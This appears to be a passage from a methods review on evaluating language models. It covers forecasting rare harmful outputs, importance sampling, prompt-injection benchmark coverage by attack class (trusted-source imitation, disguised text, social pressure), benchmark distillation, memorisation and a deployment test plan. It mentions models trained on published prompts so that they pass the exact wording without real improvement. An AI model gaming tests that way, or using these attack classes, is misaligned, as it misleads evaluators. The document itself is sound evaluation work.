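*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two main ways the forecast can go badly wrong. The highest scores may follow a curve instead of a line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in later use. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these and so give little information about them, but ten billion uses will include about 100.

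They tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. In one of the worse cases, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to predict the highest score among another 2,050. The prediction was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the second group was only about eight times larger and the prompts had been split between the groups at random.

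*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more reliable forecast, which used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful prompts to predict the worst case among the rest. But the set consisted of 309 requests, each paraphrased 25 ways. If the split was random, nearly every request would appear in both parts, so the result is weak evidence that the forecast would work for new kinds of request.

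#### Searching for failures

Researchers can also search for failures deliberately, but then they have to correct for how often the prompts they test occur in real use. In importance sampling, they include risky prompts more often than users send them and give each one less weight. Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a model fails on 5% of attacks and on nothing else. The overall failure rate is 5 in a million, and a researcher can estimate it from a few hundred attacks instead of millions of prompts sampled from real use. The method requires a good estimate of how common attacks are, which competitions can't provide.

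*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared importance sampling with a form of extrapolation on small models. Importance sampling worked better, and both beat ordinary random sampling. However, Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

Another approach moves towards severe failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts that pass the same threshold, and repeat. If three successive rounds each keep the top tenth, the remaining prompts represent the most extreme one in 1,000 of the original population.

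One study used as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long output. But its prompts are strings of tokens drawn from a mathematical distribution, and the paper cautions that the results don't estimate how often this happens in deployment.

### What injection benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can also miss failures because it contains too few kinds of prompt. *SoK*, which merged twenty public sets of injection prompts, introduces PIAtlas, a common vocabulary that sorts attacks into one or more of six classes by how their text is constructed. A language model labelled 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. The first author labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed closely (F1 of 0.97).

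The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences covered only two to four of the six classes. A good score on one of them therefore shows resistance to some kinds of manipulation, but may be weak evidence of resistance to the others.

The competition had a different mix. Participants, who could adapt to the defences, made much more use of three classes:

| Class, in general terms | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition templates |
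|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted source | 35% | 76% |
| Disguising the text | 5% | 69% |
| Giving social reasons to comply | 29% | 67% |

Part of the contrast comes from how many templates each benchmark supplies. ASB accounts for 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains almost no social reasons to comply. Without ASB, the benchmark share for social reasons would be about 52%, which would remove more than half of the gap. The shares for the other two classes would be about 32% and 9%, so those gaps would remain large.

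The competition figures also count attempts whether or not they worked, and a contest with other targets and defences might produce a different mix. Benchmark designers can still use the comparison to find gaps by labelling their own prompts and those from a competition with the same vocabulary, then adding items for labels that are rare or missing in the benchmark.

### Distilling a benchmark from a large collection

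Few developers can run hundreds of thousands of prompts on every new model, but researchers can build a small benchmark from a large collection. They remove duplicates, group similar prompts, choose some from each group, and write and check the answers. If a model misses an item under every wording, as happened in DOVE, they should check the answer key before including the item. Finally, they compare scores on the subset with scores on the full collection, using models they did not use to select the prompts.

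*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reduced 350 coding tasks to 80 in this way. It took ten tasks from each of eight groups of programming languages, with two or three from each quarter of the difficulty range. A program then searched for a selection that reproduced the scores from 21 earlier evaluations, penalising any that reversed or nearly closed a gap of more than five points between two systems.

Very small subsets of benchmark items can preserve the broad order of models. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, scores on 50 items, about 0.3% of the total, had a correlation of 0.934 with scores on the full set. The researchers selected the items using 12 models and tested the selection on six others. But a correlation could be this high even if every subset score were ten points too high, or if some similar models changed places. If the 50 items behaved like a random sample,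 a score near 50% would have a standard error of 7 points.

#### Choosing items without relying on old models

Many methods for choosing benchmark items rely on how earlier models performed on them. *Scales++* (2025) calls it a "fragile assumption" that future models will fail on the same items, and instead selects items by the mental skills they require. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) cites evidence that choosing items at random and then predicting the full score by regression beats most methods that rely on past results. Those methods do worse when new models outperform the old ones, which is usually when a developer wants to use the benchmark.

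Selecting prompts by their text avoids this dependence. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) does this with embedding models and tests the approach on 35 benchmarks and 18 models. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) picks prompts that differ from one another, so that topics with many near-identical questions don't dominate.

#### How selection changes the score

Balancing the topics in a subset can change the average score. Suppose a collection has 5,000 billing questions and 500 legal questions, and a model answers 90% of the billing questions and 50% of the legal ones correctly. It would score 86% on the whole collection, but we would expect it to score 70% on a subset with 50 questions of each kind. To estimate the original score from the subset, researchers have to give each billing question ten times the weight of a legal one.

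Even a subset designed to represent the full benchmark can shift the scores. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026), most detectors of machine-written text scored slightly higher on the subset than on the full benchmark.

Selecting items that a model got wrong has a much stronger effect. Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 300 questions that A missed, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 70%, although the models are equally good. The Arena's replay set had a similar problem because its contents depended on which models the attacks had originally beaten. A benchmark made from past failures is useful for checking whether a developer has fixed them, but it doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

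### How findings age

Developers train models on text from the web, so a published prompt and its answer may enter the training data of later models. A high score can then reflect memorization instead of skill. Researchers can check for this by writing new items with the same procedure and comparing scores on the old and new items.

Suppose a new model gets 80% on the published items and 71% on the new ones. The new items may be harder, so the researchers should also run a model whose training ended before the published items came out. If that model gets 60% and 59%, the new items are only slightly harder for it, and memorisation becomes a more likely explanation for the new model's nine-point drop.

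Developers can also train a model on the prompts that a study publishes. The model may then refuse the exact wording of one appeal to authority without becoming more resistant to other appeals. A rerun should therefore include the original prompts, to check whether the published result still holds, and new prompts of the same kind, to check whether it generalises.

Users' requests also change over time. Williams and colleagues separated this effect from other sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own period. They estimate that with a perfect simulation of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold, so conversations from the previous model were still useful. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more during one model's deployment than when the next model replaced it, though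 changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Studies should therefore record the date and system prompt as well as the model's name.

When a company withdraws a model, outside researchers can still apply new scoring methods to saved responses, but they can't test new prompts on the model. Including at least one open-weight model in a study helps because researchers can run the same version years later and check whether a changed result comes from the prompts or the newer models.

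### A worked plan

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about its products and has six models to choose from. The following plan takes about 64,000 runs.

1. Screen the models on a benchmark. Run 1,000 items with known answers on all six models, using one prompt template (6,000 runs). Drop only the models that are more than about ten points behind, since a different template might close a smaller gap. Suppose three remain.

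2. Vary the prompts on a subset. Draw 200 of the items at random and combine four candidate system prompts with five phrasings of each question. Run every combination twice on the three models (24,000 runs). A small pilot can show whether to spend more of the budget on items, phrasings or repeats. The company controls the system prompt but not the customers' phrasing, so it should look for the best system prompt and average over the phrasings.

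3. Check the scoring. Compare the scores with blind human labels from every condition, and read the responses to any prompt with an unusually low score.

4. Confirm the choice on fresh items. Pick the best combination of model and system prompt and the runner-up, and write down the comparison and scoring rule in advance. Then collect 1,000 new customer questions in the customers' own words, have staff write the answers, and run both combinations twice (4,000 runs). Even if all 12 combinations were equally good, with an independent error of 2 points in each score, the winner would have looked about 3 points better than average in step 2.

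5. Look for rare failures. Run the chosen combination on 30,000 different customer messages and check for serious errors, such as revealing another customer's details. If there are none, the true rate could still be about one in 10,000. The company should also pay people to try to manipulate the assistant, and record how many attempts each person makes.

6. Publish the prompts, runs and scoring code. Include the prompts that did badly, every response, the model versions, dates and settings, the judge's prompt and the human labels. Remove customers' personal details and any attacks that still work. Keep half of the fresh items private, and run them again with some newly written ones when the company changes the model or the system prompt.
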